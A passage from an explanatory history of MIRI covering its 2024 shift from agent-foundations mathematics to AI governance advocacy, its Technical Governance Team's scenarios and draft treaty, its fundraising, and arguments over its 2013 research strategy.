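In 2024 MIRI also parted with its Agent Foundations team, which had continued the kind of mathematics MIRI chose in 2013. Team member Abram Demski had attended the July 2013 workshop and written up its main result. MIRI considered sponsoring the team as an independent group, as it had with AI Impacts, but decided against it.

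Some supporters found this hard to understand, because a halt in AI development is useful mainly if someone uses the extra time to solve the problem, and the team was trying to solve it. MIRI answered that it still funded some technical research and was glad that others would support the team, but did not have enough hope in this approach to keep paying for it.

### The Technical Governance Team

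MIRI's campaigning is different from the work it called strategic research in 2013, which was meant to find out what would help most. MIRI had already settled on an answer when it adopted its 2024 communications strategy, whose objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI.

The work of the Technical Governance Team, which MIRI set up in 2024, is closer to the earlier strategy work. Its researchers study how governments could control AI development and check that others are doing the same. The team's May 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, considers four ways the world might respond to AI.

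In an off switch and halt, countries build the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and at some point use them to halt its development. The two parts are separate, so a government that doubts the danger could still support building the off switch, just as someone who doesn't expect a fire can support installing an alarm. But rivals have to trust one another's inspections before they can use the off switch.

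In an **American national project**, the US government races to build very advanced AI first and uses its lead to control what everyone else does. This would leave fewer private companies competing, but a race gives each country a reason to neglect safety, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Winning the race would not help if the project lost control of its own AI.

Under light regulation, companies keep developing AI with little interference. This is the easiest course because governments need to do almost nothing new, but it leaves the companies to decide how much risk to take.

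Each country deters the others from building dangerous AI by threatening to sabotage their projects, for example with cyberattacks. This requires no treaty, but a country must be able to find a rival's project and tell how advanced it is, and a mistake could start a war.

MIRI prefers the first, a halt. In June 2026, its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* described a halt as the only one of the four without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. That judgment depends on MIRI's belief that nobody can yet make very advanced AI safe. Someone who thought the technical problem was nearly solved would worry less about light regulation, and might worry more about the power a worldwide ban would give governments.

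The MIRI Technical Governance Team also drafted an international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research, and in November 2025 it released a report on how the agreement would work. The training limits are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model.

Grace's work from 2013 helps explain why a limit on computing would not be enough. As algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the number needed halves every year, after five years a developer who stays just within the limit can train a model that would originally have needed 32 times as many operations as the limit allows. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the research that produces better algorithms.

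Restrictions on research are harder to enforce than restrictions on chips. In an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares said that training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. He proposed that the United States and China treat these chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring. A new algorithm, by contrast, may exist only in a few people's heads. If training methods improve enough, monitors will no longer be able to identify a developer even by the number of chips it uses.

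### MIRI's position in 2026

By the summer of 2026, MIRI was publishing daily news and commentary on AI and had argued in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, that the US government should lead a worldwide halt. Its governance team had six new papers for a workshop at a large machine learning conference. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) looked back on the first year of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book arguing for a ban. Congressman Brad Sherman had held the book up in the chamber that January.

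It is less clear whether MIRI has influenced policy. MIRI (2025) found its meetings with policymakers much more productive than a year earlier, and some members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking. MIRI said it did not yet know how much action would follow.

Donors have supported the change. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its December 2025 appeal raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, toward a goal of $6 million. About 350 people gave, and 155 previous donors contributed 62% of the money from individuals. Many previous donors were therefore willing to fund MIRI's new work, although the figures leave out those who had stopped giving. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

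MIRI planned to spend about $2.3 million on research in 2026, most of it on governance, compared with the $54,000 a year it paid Salamon and Rayhawk in 2011.

### The case for the 2013 choice

After turning to mathematics, MIRI held five workshops with 35 researchers in 2013, and Muehlhauser judged that it published about as much Friendly AI research that year as in the previous twelve years combined. He added that Yudkowsky alone had done far more unpublished work in those earlier years. The workshops helped MIRI find people to hire. MIRI also supported local study groups, and by early 2015 about 85 people had attended at least one meeting.

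One subject of the 2013 workshops was how to reason about mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, who had been a visiting researcher at MIRI, and several colleagues published a substantial result on this problem, a method called logical induction.

The method treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. If a statement has a price of 70 cents, that amount buys a ticket worth a dollar if the statement turns out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to set prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Such prices have many of the properties people want from sensible beliefs. For example, they come to reflect patterns in which statements are true long before the proofs arrive. The method is far too slow to use in practice, but it gave an exact answer to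 a previously vague question.

MIRI also claims to have been the first organisation to treat the safety of very advanced AI as a technical problem, and to have played a central part in building that field. Few would dispute that it was early, but it is harder to say how much of the field would exist without it, since *Superintelligence* and rapid progress in AI also brought people in.

Leaving strategy to others worked fairly well for some years. FHI published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and later housed a research centre on AI governance. Open Philanthropy, with Muehlhauser on its staff, paid for much more strategy work than MIRI could have done. But this left MIRI dependent on other organisations. FHI closed in April 2024, the same month MIRI explained its return to policy in its newsletter, though MIRI had already made that decision.

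### The case against it

MIRI writes that its own efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", in which companies are on course to build AI smarter than people before anyone knows how to make it safe. This doesn't prove that MIRI chose wrongly in 2013. A few strategists might also have failed to prevent it, and a small chance of solving the technical problem could have been worth taking.

There is better evidence against one of the reasons MIRI gave at the time, that mathematics would attract academics more easily than strategy would. Of the 35 researchers who came to the 2013 workshops, only three were assistant professors or more senior, and almost all were under 30. The workshops led to less independent research than Muehlhauser had hoped. The leading researchers he spoke to most often complained that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough to follow without great effort.

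MIRI gave up more of this advantage in 2018, when it adopted a policy of keeping some results private. Outside mathematicians cannot check or build on results they are not allowed to see. MIRI may have been right to keep dangerous ideas private, but the policy made its research less like the open academic work it had described in 2013.

The loss on the strategy side is harder to measure. In early 2014 Muehlhauser decided that MIRI's strategy hours were best spent explaining finished work, and a few months later MIRI decided to reduce those hours. Some of the backlog surely reached readers through Bostrom's book. Dai had originally worried that such work would stay in private notes and conversations, and it is impossible to tell how much of the rest did.

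Some critics also regret the sale of the Singularity Summit. An annual conference with a thousand guests would have been useful when MIRI later wanted to address the public. However, MIRI would have had to keep running it for a decade before then, and the Summit's audience came to hear about many technologies besides AI.

### How much had changed by 2024

MIRI could hardly have run its present campaign in 2013, when few politicians had heard of the risks and there was no AI system that illustrated them. Muehlhauser published early findings that year on how well policymakers would handle advanced AI, but he considered them only a small step towards testing MIRI's assumptions.

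The technology has also made a treaty easier to imagine. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong expected inspectors to need access to scientists and computers everywhere. Today the leading companies train their models in enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make. Governments can look for these data centres and chips. Nobody knew in 2013 that AI would develop this way, so a researcher designing a treaty then would probably have spent much of their time on the wrong inspections.

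These changes explain the campaign better than the gap before it. By about 2020 it was clear that the most capable models needed very large amounts of computing, and studying how to monitor it did not require an audience in Congress. At the time, MIRI was deciding what to do after its main technical programme had failed. It did not set up a governance team until 2024, by which time it believed that very advanced AI might be only a few years away.
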